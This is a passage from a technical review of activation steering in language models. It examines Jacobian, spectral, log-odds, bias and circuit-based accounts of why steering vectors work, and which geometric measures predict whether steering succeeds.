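The Jacobian is more useful when the researcher specifies the output first. The small displacement that increases w·Ph most efficiently points along Pᵀw, where w is the desired direction at the later layer. In the formality example, the log-odds are the second output number, so w is (0, 1) and Pᵀw is (1, −1). Moving along this direction changes the choice of word most, even though P amplifies it least.

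Gurnee and colleagues apply this idea to single words with lens vectors, which they compute using a Jacobian averaged over many prompts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested such vectors in 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, adding the vectors for 300 words, one at a time, about halfway through each network. In 18 of the models, 92% to 100% of the words became the most likely of 1,500 candidates when their vectors were added. In the remaining model, Qwen3-8B, only 52% did at that depth, but 98.7% did when the vectors were added about three quarters of the way through.

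The dot product of two words' lens vectors also predicted how much steering toward one would raise the other's log-probability. The rank correlation averaged 0.70, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 when the researchers shuffled the words. This is good evidence that a linear account of the later layers can predict the effect of steering, even at strengths that change the top word. That account doesn't require the chosen direction to be dominant. But a word is an easier target than a trait such as formality, for which no single row of the unembedding gives w.

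Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, steers with a whole matrix instead of a vector. The matrix is the exact linear equivalent described earlier, which reproduces a model's computation on one prompt by freezing its nonlinear parts. Golden computed it up to a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", then applied it to the input embeddings x of a new prompt:

h′ = λh + (1 − λ)Dx

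Here D is the frozen matrix, with a separate one for each token, and λ sets how much of the original activation h remains. Given the prompt "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, and Gemma 3 12B continued with a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Golden calls these pilot results, and they consist of one example from each of three models.

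Golden uses the singular vectors of such matrices to read their content as words, not to steer. But the linear equivalents have very uneven singular values, so Dx may lie mostly along the top output singular vector for any new prompt. The method would then add nearly the same direction every time, with a strength and sign that depend on the prompt, much like Li and Altafini's rank-one edit of the last layer. This could explain why a map that is exact only for "The Golden Gate" has a sensible effect on other prompts. Golden also found that the input and output singular vectors differ substantially in language models, so a direction with a large effect doesn't necessarily persist.

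### The direction a predictor is sensitive to

The most successful use of a top eigenvector takes it from a matrix that describes a separate predictor, not the network. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) train a predictor at each layer to recognize a concept from labelled activations, then steer with the top eigenvector of the predictor's average gradient outer product, M.

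For a linear predictor f(h) = w·h, the gradient is w everywhere, so M is wwᵀ and its top eigenvector is w. The top eigenvector is also w for logistic regression, because the gradient changes in size but always points along w. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) lists the weight vector of a linear classifier and the top eigenvector of M as alternatives to the difference in means. These two alternatives differ only when the predictor used to compute M is nonlinear.

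Beaglehole and colleagues use a nonlinear predictor called a Recursive Feature Machine. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces it to a 2024 proposal that trained neural networks emphasize the top directions of their own average gradient outer products. The machine first predicts the label of an activation mainly from the labels of nearby training examples. It then computes M from the predictor's gradients and measures distance again, as

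distance(a, b) = √((a − b)ᵀM(a − b))

before fitting a new predictor and repeating the process. Differences that did not affect the prediction now count for less. In the formality example, the two formal texts start 8 apart. If M has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), the distance between them becomes 0, because they differ only in y.

Beaglehole and colleagues add the resulting vector at every layer, so it matters less whether any one addition persists. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to restate Python programs in JavaScript, and GPT-4o rated the results. The Recursive Feature Machine did best overall, and linear and logistic regression also beat both difference in means and the top principal component of the differences. Steering with the principal component produced no valid programs. The researchers checked 15 top-rated programs by hand, and 14 ran and passed at least five tests. All the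 methods performed about equally well at translating between human languages.

They also steered Llama to interpret "Newton" as the American football player Cam Newton. With the principal component, the model described a basketball player who had won championships with the Los Angeles Lakers, so this vector had apparently captured something about sport but not the particular person. With the vector from the Recursive Feature Machine, the model answered about the football player. In these comparisons, directions chosen using the concept's labels worked better than directions chosen for their variance.

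These theories don't explain why a direction that detects a concept should also steer toward it. Like any probe, the predictor contains no information about what later layers do with the concept. Beaglehole and colleagues call the link between detection and steering a fundamental open question. They point out that one can tell English from Chinese by the characters alone, so there is no reason to expect that a direction separating the two languages would make a model translate.

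### Where the response curves most

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, argue that steering vectors should avoid the directions to which a model is most sensitive. They choose a target token for each behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and compute the Hessian of its loss with respect to the steering vector. This Hessian is

H = α² × average of [Zᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Z + a term for the curvature of the later layers]

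where Z is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the token scores, p is the vector of token probabilities, and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. They say that the first term usually dominates, so the sharpest directions are mostly ones that the later layers amplify.

With only two tokens, the first term for one prompt is p(1 − p)ggᵀ, where p is now the target token's probability and g is the gradient of its log-odds. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so prompts where p is near 0.5 contribute most. On any single prompt, g is then both the sharpest direction and the most efficient one for steering.

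The sharpest direction can be a poor one to steer along when g points in different directions on different prompts. Suppose g is (5, 1) on half the prompts and (−5, 1) on the other half, with equal p. The average of ggᵀ has 25 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the sharpest direction is (1, 0), which pushes half the prompts strongly the wrong way. The flat direction, (0, 1), pushes every prompt slightly the right way. High curvature doesn't make a direction bad in itself, because if g were (5, 1) on all the prompts, the sharpest direction would be the best one to steer along.

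Azizi and colleagues attribute the failures to amplification that varies erratically between inputs. This explanation needs direct evidence, because Skifstad and colleagues found that the singular values of single-layer Jacobians had very similar profiles across prompts. However, similar singular values don't guarantee similar directions.

Their experiments covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, four behaviours (sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal) and three layers per model, for 36 conditions in all. In each condition, they projected the difference in means onto the 15 sharpest directions, rescaled the projection to the original length and steered with it. An average of 53% to 100% of samples went against the intended behaviour, depending on the condition.

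The lower part of that range is weak evidence against sharp directions, because random directions gave rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions. Sharp directions gave rates of 86% or less in 19 of the 36 conditions. The measure may also inflate the rates for both kinds of direction. Azizi and colleagues define the shift as the probability of the target token minus that of an opposing token, without subtracting the same difference for the unsteered model. If they computed it that way, a vector that did nothing would still count as reversing the behaviour on every prompt where the model already preferred the opposing token.

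Erratic effects can't easily explain the rates near 100% for refusal in both Qwen and Llama, because a vector whose effect varied erratically from prompt to prompt should move about half the samples the right way. If a vector really moves every sample the wrong way, its effect is consistent, and for small changes the opposite vector would work. The first token can also mislead. In a separate test on harmless requests, sharp refusal vectors made Qwen and Llama refuse 95% to 97% of the time, although the first-token results suggested that such vectors discourage refusal.

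The evidence for removing sharp directions is better. Azizi and colleagues subtracted the sharp component from the difference in means. This component made up only about 1–5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector had a cosine above 0.974 with the original. In generated text, the cleaned vector outperformed the original in all 25 conditions. When they steered Qwen toward refusing harmful requests, the original vector lowered its refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%. The gains on sycophancy were much smaller, about 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a larger run.

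Sign only partly explains why the original vector failed on refusal. At one layer of Qwen, reversing the whole vector raised the refusal rate from 44% to 68%, but removing the sharp component raised it to 98%. In another test on Qwen, removing only the sharpest direction raised the rate to 90%.

It is less clear that lower curvature caused the improvement. The paper reports that removal reduces curvature by a median factor of 4, but this figure is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the sixteenth, so it compares two upper bounds on curvature. If those eigenvalues are 4 and 1, all eigenvalues are positive, and 5% of the vector's squared length is sharp, the sharp part contributes at most 0.2 to the curvature along the vector. The rest contributes anything from almost 0 to 0.95. Removal could therefore eliminate less than a fifth of the actual curvature or nearly all of it.

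A second comparison, in Llama, has a similar problem because the researchers rescaled the sharp component to full length, about six times its length inside the original vector. Steering with the rescaled component changed the model's predictions about as much as steering with the whole vector did, and the paper concludes that this component, with 2.6% of the squared length, accounts for essentially the whole change. Removing the component from the vector is a more relevant test, and it reduced the change in predictions by a factor of 3 to 4.

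Power Steering looks for directions that later layers amplify, and Azizi and colleagues remove them, yet both methods beat the plain difference in means. These results are compatible because Power Steering tests amplified directions one at a time and keeps one with a useful effect, whereas a difference in means contains a little of many amplified directions. Their proportions and signs depend partly on chance features of the examples. Later layers magnify these components, which can interfere with the vector's intended effect.

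Azizi and colleagues also checked whether sharp directions are the ones along which activations vary most. For sentiment at one layer of Qwen, they compared the 15 sharpest directions with the top 15 principal components of activations on ordinary text. The average cosine between the two subspaces was 0.077, about the same as for two random subspaces. Removing the principal components from the steering vector made steering slightly worse, so the benefit of removing sharp directions doesn't extend to every kind of dominant direction.

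### Where concept vectors lie in the unembedding's spectrum

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, report that differences in means tend to avoid dominant directions altogether. The matrix in question is

Σ = average of γγᵀ + a small multiple of the identity

where the vectors γ are the unembedding rows for the tokens of one language. It therefore describes the model's vocabulary, not its activations or its layers.

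Σ is still related to amplification. If we ignore the final normalization, adding δ to the final activation changes each token's score by γ·δ. The average squared change is δᵀΣδ, apart from the small identity term, so the top eigenvector of Σ is the direction that changes token scores most at the last step. But Acharya and colleagues don't subtract the mean row, so some of that change may raise all scores equally, which has no effect on the softmax probabilities.

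They computed vectors for 27 word-level concepts, such as male versus female or country versus capital, from the final layer of 17 models. For each vector, they took eigenvectors of Σ in order of decreasing eigenvalue until these covered half of the vector's squared length. The eigenvectors needed accounted for 92.6% of the sum of the eigenvalues on average for the concept vectors, and 75.8% for random vectors. The random figure exceeds 50% because a few large eigenvalues make up much of the sum, while a random vector is spread evenly over all the eigenvectors.

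The pattern doesn't hold in every model. In Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, the concept vectors were about as close to the dominant directions as random vectors would be, and in OLMoE-1B-7B they were closer. All 17 models have negative scores on the paper's other measure, which would be zero for a vector whose squared length was spread across the eigenvectors in exact proportion to their eigenvalues. But random vectors also have negative scores, so a negative score alone doesn't show that concept vectors lie away from the dominant directions.

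Subtraction alone could produce the effect, because the activations of two related words share large components that cancel. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders and the weights of linear probes, neither of which involves subtracting means. Both again gave negative scores, but on Qwen2.5-3B the score for the probes was −0.185, only slightly lower than the −0.175 for random vectors.

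Park and colleagues' theory suggests comparing concept vectors through the inverse of Σ, and Acharya and colleagues originally asked whether this helps carry a concept from one language to another. They rescaled the vectors using Σ, aligned the two languages with a rotation, and compared the result with alignment alone. As a randomization test, they repeated the procedure with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues as Σ but random eigenvectors. Over 68 combinations of model and language pair, Σ improved the alignment 50.3% of the time and the randomized matrix 51.0% (p = 0.95). The particular eigenvectors of Σ therefore made no detectable difference to transfer between languages, but the test did not examine whether concept vectors avoid the top eigenvectors.

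Park and colleagues' theory may explain the avoidance. In it, the steering vector for a concept is the inverse of Σ times the difference between unembedding rows. If Σ has eigenvalues 9 and 1 and the difference is (3, 1), the steering vector is (0.33, 1), so the difference lies mostly along the top direction but the steering vector lies mostly outside it. In the four models where Acharya and colleagues compared concept word pairs with random ones, they found that the differences between unembedding rows for concept pairs leaned toward the top directions of Σ, but the activation vectors did not. The explanation applies most directly to the final layer, where they took their vectors, rather than to the middle layers, where people usually steer.

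Acharya and colleagues also tested whether steering along the top directions does more damage to fluency. They split each concept vector into its parts along the top tenth, the middle and the bottom tenth of the eigenvectors, steered with each part at four layers at once, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia passages. In Gemma-2-2B, the top part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the bottom part by 1.8% at the same strength setting. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were 383% and 223%. The top part also did more damage in Llama-3.2-3B, but not in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B. In Qwen, the bottom part did far more damage at high strength. Acharya and colleagues chose which strengths to report after seeing all the results. They suggest confining steering vectors to the low-eigenvalue directions to preserve fluency, but their results support this only for the Gemma and Llama models.

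## Explanations that rest on what later layers read

A vector that no layer amplifies much can still change a model's answer if a later component reads it. A component reads a vector when its output depends on how far its input extends along that vector. These explanations rely on the residual connection to carry the vector to that component, but they don't require the vector to lie along the top eigenvector or singular vector of any matrix.

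### Steering as a shift in log-odds

Bigelow and colleagues describe a language model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the concept given a prompt are the log-odds before the prompt (the prior) plus a term for how strongly the prompt supports the concept (the evidence). They propose that steering changes the prior and that examples in the prompt change the evidence.

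The argument assumes that the log-odds are a linear function of the activation, w·h + k. Steering turns this into

w·(h + αv) + k = (w·h + k) + α(w·v)

The last term doesn't contain h, so steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt, as a change of prior would.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives one reason to expect this linear form. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the training data, matching the log-odds of concepts leads a model to represent them as directions. Its experiments suggest that such directions can also emerge when those assumptions don't hold. However, the proof concerns the unembedding, while Bigelow and colleagues steer Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 of 32, where they have to assume the linear form.

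Suppose a model gives the answer that fits a persona 1% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 99. A vector with α(w·v) = 2.3 multiplies the odds by 10, which raises the probability to 9%. If four examples in the prompt also multiply the odds by 10, steering and examples together raise the probability to 50%. Another tenfold increase in the odds raises it to 91%. Equal steps in log-odds therefore change the probability only slightly near 0% and 100% and much more in between.

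Each additional example adds less evidence than the one before, so the full model is

log-odds = b + aα + gNˢ

where N is the number of examples, s is an exponent below 1, and a, b and g are constants. If s is 0.5 in the example above, the unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach 50%, and the steered model needs four.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this formula on five personas, using yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. For each combination of 29 strengths and 25 numbers of examples, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 prompts. They then fitted the formula with some strengths left out and used it to predict the results at those strengths. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama's probabilities. They also predicted the crossover points, where the persona's answer becomes the more likely one, and these correlated at 0.97 with the observed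 points. Results were similar in two other small models and in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

The omitted strengths were next to strengths used in the fit, which makes them easier to predict. But the formula has only four adjustable constants for 725 averages, and it would have failed if the vector's effect on the log-odds had depended strongly on the number of examples.

The design also rules out the possibility that the vector works only through the direct path to the output. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, but the direct path favours the same word on every statement, so it would help on one half and hurt on the other. Later layers must therefore combine the vector with the statement.

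The formula holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. In Llama, the log-odds rose roughly in proportion to strength up to 3 on three of the datasets and up to 1.5 on the other two. At much larger strengths, the model chose between the answers at chance, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

The formula also doesn't describe individual prompts. A change of prior moves the odds in the same direction on every prompt, but Braun and colleagues found that steering shifted many samples the wrong way. The two results can both be right, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many prompts.

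### Whether steering recreates the model's own state

If steering gave the model the same belief that examples do, copying the activation that the examples produce should work too. Shih and colleagues tested this with function vectors in Qwen and Llama. They took prompts whose examples had shuffled answers and replaced the last token's activation at one layer with the activation from a prompt with correct examples.

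Replacing the activation at that layer alone produced 1.4% of the effect of also replacing it at every remaining layer in Qwen, and −1.5% in Llama. The function vectors had produced 54% and 82% of that effect, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical activation difference between the two kinds of prompt. When the researchers shortened them to that length, the vectors produced 0.7% and 1.7%. Steering at these layers therefore doesn't work by recreating the activation that correct examples produce there. The model may still hold the relevant state at other tokens or build it in later layers.

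Shih and colleagues also built a case where an edit does change a state that the model uses. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves in a small puzzle and write down the state after each move. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the activation and left the written text unchanged. In the two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly.

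A function vector for one of these puzzles also produced the target state in 64% of cases. But its cosine similarity with the direct edit was only 0.25, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace the researchers had edited. Similar answers can therefore come from quite different changes to the activation.

Another test kept a word task the same but changed which labels stood for its answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect didn't reverse with them, and part of it stayed attached to the original words. If steering had changed a belief about the task, the effect should have carried over to the new labels. Persona vectors favour "Yes" on some statements and "No" on others, so they can't be tied to one word in this way. The idea of a changed prior may therefore suit them better than it suits function vectors.

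### Why a difference in means finds a usable direction

The log-odds argument works for any vector that has a positive dot product with w, but it doesn't explain why subtracting two averages should produce a good steering vector. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this difference in means is the best possible direction, meaning that it crosses the boundary between two classes of activations in the shortest step.

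Their proposition assumes that the activations of both classes taken together have an elliptical distribution, which means that points of equal density form ellipsoids around a common centre. It also assumes that a flat boundary separates the classes and is perpendicular to one of the axes of those ellipsoids, which are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix.

The proof uses reflection. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, with a variance of 100 in the first and 1 in the second, and an activation belongs to the refusal class if its second coordinate is positive. Each refusal activation, such as (10, 1), has an equally likely mirror image, (−10, 1), so the first coordinate averages to zero in the refusal class, and likewise in the other class. The difference in means therefore points along (0, 1). This direction is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the classes,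 so moving along it is the shortest way to cross.

Here the variance along the steering direction is a hundredth of the variance along the other axis, so the direction doesn't have to be dominant. Bodin and colleagues call the second assumption mild for this reason. But the result is very sensitive to the angle of the boundary. For an elliptical distribution, the difference in means points along Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix and w is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. If the boundary tilts by 6 degrees, so that w is (0.1, 1), the difference in means points along (10, 1). Its cosine with w is 0.20, so a step along it has to be five times as long as a step along w to cross the boundary. Activations in language models vary far more along some directions than others, so a small tilt could matter a lot.

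The first assumption can fail too. If the two classes form clusters with a gap between them, the activations as a whole don't have an elliptical distribution, even if each cluster does. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that when two such clusters have the same covariance, the direction that best separates them depends on that covariance as well as on the difference in means. In a test of steering an image generator toward one dog breed, a classifier recognized the breed in 6.2% of images made with the difference in means and 30.5% of those made with a direction from a Recursive Feature Machine.

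The proposition also defines the boundary by the examples' labels. As with a probe, crossing this boundary therefore changes the model's behaviour only if later layers respond to the same boundary.

A much weaker condition explains why the difference in means usually helps at all. Suppose a later component reads the activation through a linear score u·h. Adding the difference in means changes this score by the average score of examples with the trait minus the average score of examples without it. If examples with the trait score higher on average, the vector moves the score in the intended direction, whatever the shape of the distribution. In the tilted example, the dot product of (10, 1) with w is positive (2), so the vector is inefficient but still works. For the same reason, the vector also affects components that respond to unwanted differences between the two groups, such as topic or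 length.

Bodin and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about the choice of examples than about the proposition. They expected a vector to work best when its examples come from the model's own fine-tuning data. For Tülu-3-8B, whose training data are public, they measured the share of prompts on which at least one steering strength switched the model between refusing and complying. Vectors from three of its training datasets scored 0.92 to 0.99, and vectors from four other datasets scored 0.73 to 0.98. But the three datasets had a larger average advantage in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.09) than in Tülu (0.07), although they have no known overlap with Llama's fine-tuning data, so they may just contain better examples.

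### Steering as a change of bias

Many layers of a network multiply their input x by a weight matrix W and add a fixed vector b, called the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write steering and fine-tuning as changes to the same equation:

output = (W + m₁ΔW)x + (b + m₂Δb)

Activation steering sets ΔW to zero and m₂Δb to αv, so it changes the output by the same amount for every input. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that trains few parameters, leaves the bias unchanged and adds a low-rank matrix ΔW to the weights, so the change in output depends on the input x.

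*First-Order Steering* (2026) uses this relationship to turn LoRA updates into steering vectors. It estimates how an update would change the activations on a set of inputs, then takes the mean of those changes, which is the constant vector closest to them on average. The mean keeps what the changes share but not how they vary between inputs. For example, if an update adds (1, 1) on one input and (1, −1) on another, the steering vector is (1, 0).

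How much this loss matters depends on the task. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) trained interventions at the outputs of blocks throughout the network and came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training 0.04% as many parameters. It warns that the link between weight updates and activation changes may not hold for large changes. Steering at many layers is also more flexible than adding one vector once.

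The bias equation is exact, but it is equally true of a random vector, so it can't explain why some vectors work. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that during training, a network's activations stay near a limited region, which they call a manifold. On this account, a short enough steering vector moves the activation toward the concept while keeping it near the manifold, so later layers process it normally. If the vector is too long, the activation leaves the manifold, and later layers no longer process it reliably.

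They test this with pairs of answers to the same question, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite. Preference is the log-odds of the first answer against the second. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either answer. If the answers have probabilities of 2% and 1%, the odds between them are 2 to 1 and their total probability is 3%. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.8% and 0.1%, the odds rise to 8 to 1 and the total falls to 0.9%, so preference increases while utility decreases.

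With α as the steering strength, the formulas are

preference = (rα + β)D(α) + c

utility = β′D(α) + c′

where r, β, c, β′ and c′ are constants. D describes how reliably later layers can process the activation. For positive strengths,

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

where α₀ is the strength at which the activation is closest to the manifold, and L and p control how quickly reliability falls. With r = 1, β′ = 5, L = 16, p = 1 and the other constants at zero, raising the strength from 1 to 4 to 12 changes preference from 0.9 to 2.0 to 1.2, and utility from 4.7 to 2.5 to 0.5. At first, a stronger vector trades quality for control. Later it loses both.

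Xu and colleagues measured these curves in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B for steering vectors, LoRA and direct changes to a few weights. The curves had similar shapes for all three methods. Preference rose roughly in proportion to strength at first and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength. The formulas explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in preference and at least 96% of the variation in utility.

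This is good evidence that the trade-off extends beyond steering vectors, but weaker evidence for the manifold. The preference formula has nine adjustable constants when negative strengths are included, and it can fit quite different outcomes. With p = 0.5 in the example, preference levels off near 4 instead of falling. The curves could also level off because the final normalization removes the vector's length, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed without assuming a manifold. A direct test would measure how far steered activations are from normal ones, and whether utility falls as that distance grows.

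The definition of utility also exaggerates the loss of quality. Utility counts only two particular answers, so it falls when steering makes the model prefer a third answer that is just as good.

The formula can fit a vector's effects closely even when the vector controls behaviour poorly. For the difference-in-means vector in Gemma, the formula explained 97% of the variation in preference on questions about psychopathy, but the vector raised accuracy only from 50% to 53%. Trained vectors reached 97% to 99% accuracy. The researchers also designed a training objective that rewards preference and penalizes loss of utility. On writing tasks given a combined score from 0 to 2 for concept, instructions and fluency, Gemma scored 1.65 with a vector trained on this objective, 1.62 with a weight update trained on it, and 1.06 with the difference in means. A constant vector can therefore match a weight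 update on these tasks, but its score depends heavily on how researchers compute it.

### Which components respond to a refusal vector

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) looked for the components that carry the effect of refusal vectors in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They treated each model as a network of connections between attention heads, MLPs and the output, and estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference between steered and unsteered answers. They then kept the steered values on the most important connections and reset the rest to their unsteered values. Keeping about 10% of the connections steered recovered 85% of the effect.

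In two of the models, the difference in means and two vectors trained by different methods at the same layer had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other, but their circuits (the sets of important connections) overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%.

An attention head could respond to a steering vector by attending to different tokens or by producing different output from the tokens it already attends to. Cheng and colleagues blocked these two routes one at a time and measured how much of the steering effect disappeared.

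| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of the steering effect |
|---|---|
| Any change in where heads attend | 8.8% |
| Any change in the values that heads read from tokens | 64% |
| Only the vector's own contribution to those values | 47% |
| The vector's own contribution to the MLPs' inputs | 45% |

The losses add up to more than 100% because the routes overlap. Attention values and MLPs each carry much of the effect, and changes in where heads attend carry little.

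Part of this result may come from adding the same vector to every token. If every token's key changes by the same amount, all of a query's dot products with the keys change equally, so the attention weights after softmax stay the same. Only changes to the query can then redirect attention, apart from the effects of normalization and position encoding. The result might differ if researchers steered only one token.

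The effect of steering also depends on where researchers add the vector. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studies methods that add a vector directly to the queries inside attention heads. Each token's attention score then changes according to how well its key matches the vector, so this steering can redirect attention.

The values explain how a vector with no obvious meaning can have a meaningful effect. Each head multiplies the normalized vector by its own value and output matrices, producing a new direction that doesn't depend on the prompt. When the researchers applied the unembedding to one trained vector for Gemma-2-2B, it produced unrelated words. After one head transformed the vector, the top words included "prohibition" and "forbidding". Another head had a negative effect and wrote the opposite of what the steering required. The effect therefore comes largely from the directions that the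 heads write, which needn't resemble the original vector.

Cheng and colleagues also set most of each vector's coordinates to zero, keeping those where a small change contributed most to the steered answer. Zeroing about 85% of the coordinates in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama preserved most of the steering effect. The remaining coordinates overlapped between methods more than chance would predict. This may explain how vectors with low cosine similarity can use the same circuit. They may share a small part that later components read and differ in the rest.

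The study covers only refusal and one layer per model, and it doesn't examine what the MLPs compute. The vectors may also share circuits more because of the behaviour than because of the vectors themselves, since any vector that works has to affect the components that produce a refusal.

### Where the predictions differ from the spectral ones

In the notation of the singular-vector argument, the Jacobian P turns a small displacement δ into a sum of terms σᵢ(aᵢ·δ)bᵢ. If the component that determines the behaviour reads the later activation along w, δ changes its input by

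σ₁(a₁·δ)(w·b₁) + σ₂(a₂·δ)(w·b₂) + …

Under a theory based on dominant directions, the first term should be the largest because σ₁ is. If steering also depends on what later layers read, then w·bᵢ matters too, and a less amplified vector can steer better. In the earlier formality example, the later layers stretched (1, 1) twice as much as (1, −1), but only (1, −1) changed the choice of word. The two theories give the same prediction only when the component reads the direction that the network amplifies most.

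Vectors for refusal and formality have different effects. This would be hard to explain if later layers all read a single dominant direction, but separate components could produce this difference by reading separate directions.

A more direct test is to block the components that read the steering vector. When Cheng and colleagues froze the attention values, the vector remained in the residual stream but lost 64% of its effect, so its persistence alone can't explain steering. Amplification could still be part of the explanation, because attention values help amplify a displacement.

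The clearest evidence that a direction can persist without controlling the model's choices comes from very strong steering, where the direction persists almost perfectly. The simple log-odds formula predicts that the persona's answer will become almost certain, but in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments the model's choices returned to chance. Xu and colleagues' formula allows for this result because it includes the later layers' declining ability to process the activation.

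## Whether geometry predicts where steering succeeds

A theory of why steering works should also predict where it fails. Several studies have computed a geometric quantity from a model's activations or weights, steered the model, and checked whether the quantity predicted the result. Most of these quantities describe a single layer, so they could predict success well even if persistence across layers had no effect on steering.

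### Agreement between examples

When researchers compute a difference in means from paired examples, they average one difference per pair. A pair might be a question followed by an answer that shows the behaviour, and the same question followed by one that doesn't. Directional agreement is

agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i and v is the mean of all the differences.

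Suppose four pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with the mean, so the agreement is 0.95. Four pairs for another behaviour give (3, 1), (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). These differences are just as long, but their mean is only (1, 0). Their cosines with the mean are 0.95, 0.95, −0.32 and −0.32, so the agreement is 0.32.

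The scattered differences produce a steering vector that is a third as long as the coherent one and points against two of the four differences. If each prompt responds to movement along its own difference, the coherent vector moves every prompt 2.8 units in the intended direction. The scattered vector moves two prompts 0.9 units the right way and the other two 0.3 units the wrong way. Tripling its length makes up for the weak push on the first two prompts but also moves the other two three times as far in the wrong direction.

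Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured agreement for 36 behaviours at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs of multiple-choice answers for each. Behaviours with higher agreement shifted further in the intended direction on 500 new questions, and fewer of their answers shifted the wrong way. Both rank correlations were statistically significant.

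The correlation between agreement and the size of the shift is partly an artifact of vector length, because Braun added each vector at its original length, and differences that point in scattered directions average to a short vector. If all the differences are equally long, the agreement is the length of their mean divided by that common length. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The correlation with wrong-way shifts is better evidence, since lengthening a vector doesn't change which way a small push moves each answer.

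Raising the agreement didn't make steering more reliable, however. Braun also built vectors from prompts with added instructions or worked examples that encouraged the behaviour in one half of each pair and discouraged it in the other. Agreement rose, and with some of these prompts ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full data. But no type of prompt clearly steered better than the others. According to *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cosines between vectors from different prompt types were as low as 0.07. An instruction that appears in every pair probably adds a similar component to every difference, which raises the agreement whether or not later layers respond to that component.

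### Separation of the two groups

Another way to assess a steering vector is to compare the distance between the two groups of activations with the spread within each group. Braun projected the activations onto the steering direction and computed

d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √(average of the two variances)

If the group means are 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Across the 36 behaviours, d′ also correlated significantly with the size of the shift and the share of shifts in the wrong direction.

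Braun also found that trained linear classifiers could separate the groups with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers, and a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels. The result therefore doesn't show that the model has a clean direction that the difference in means misses.

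Bhattarai and Alhanai extended these tests to 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, and to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = ‖v‖² / (V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two groups, each summed over all coordinates. They defined steerability as the increase in the behaviour's average log-odds per unit of steering strength. Over all combinations of dataset and layer, SNR had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with steerability, depending on the model. Directional agreement did nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. Pooled over models, the correlation for SNR was still 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset, and also 0.74 after they controlled for the layer. SNR therefore helps predict both which datasets are steerable and which layers suit a given dataset.

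The vector's length again affects both SNR and steerability. Suppose two datasets have the same spread, but one has a mean difference twice as long. That dataset's SNR is four times as high, and each unit of steering strength adds a vector twice as long. SNR and steerability would then rise together even if both directions were equally effective per unit of length.

To test what SNR measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from a known concept direction and a random mixture of other features. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched the true direction, but only −0.33 with the number of other active features. This suggests that noisy examples simply give a poor estimate of the concept's direction. The artificial activations don't pass through later layers, so persistence can't have contributed to this result.

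### Choosing the layer

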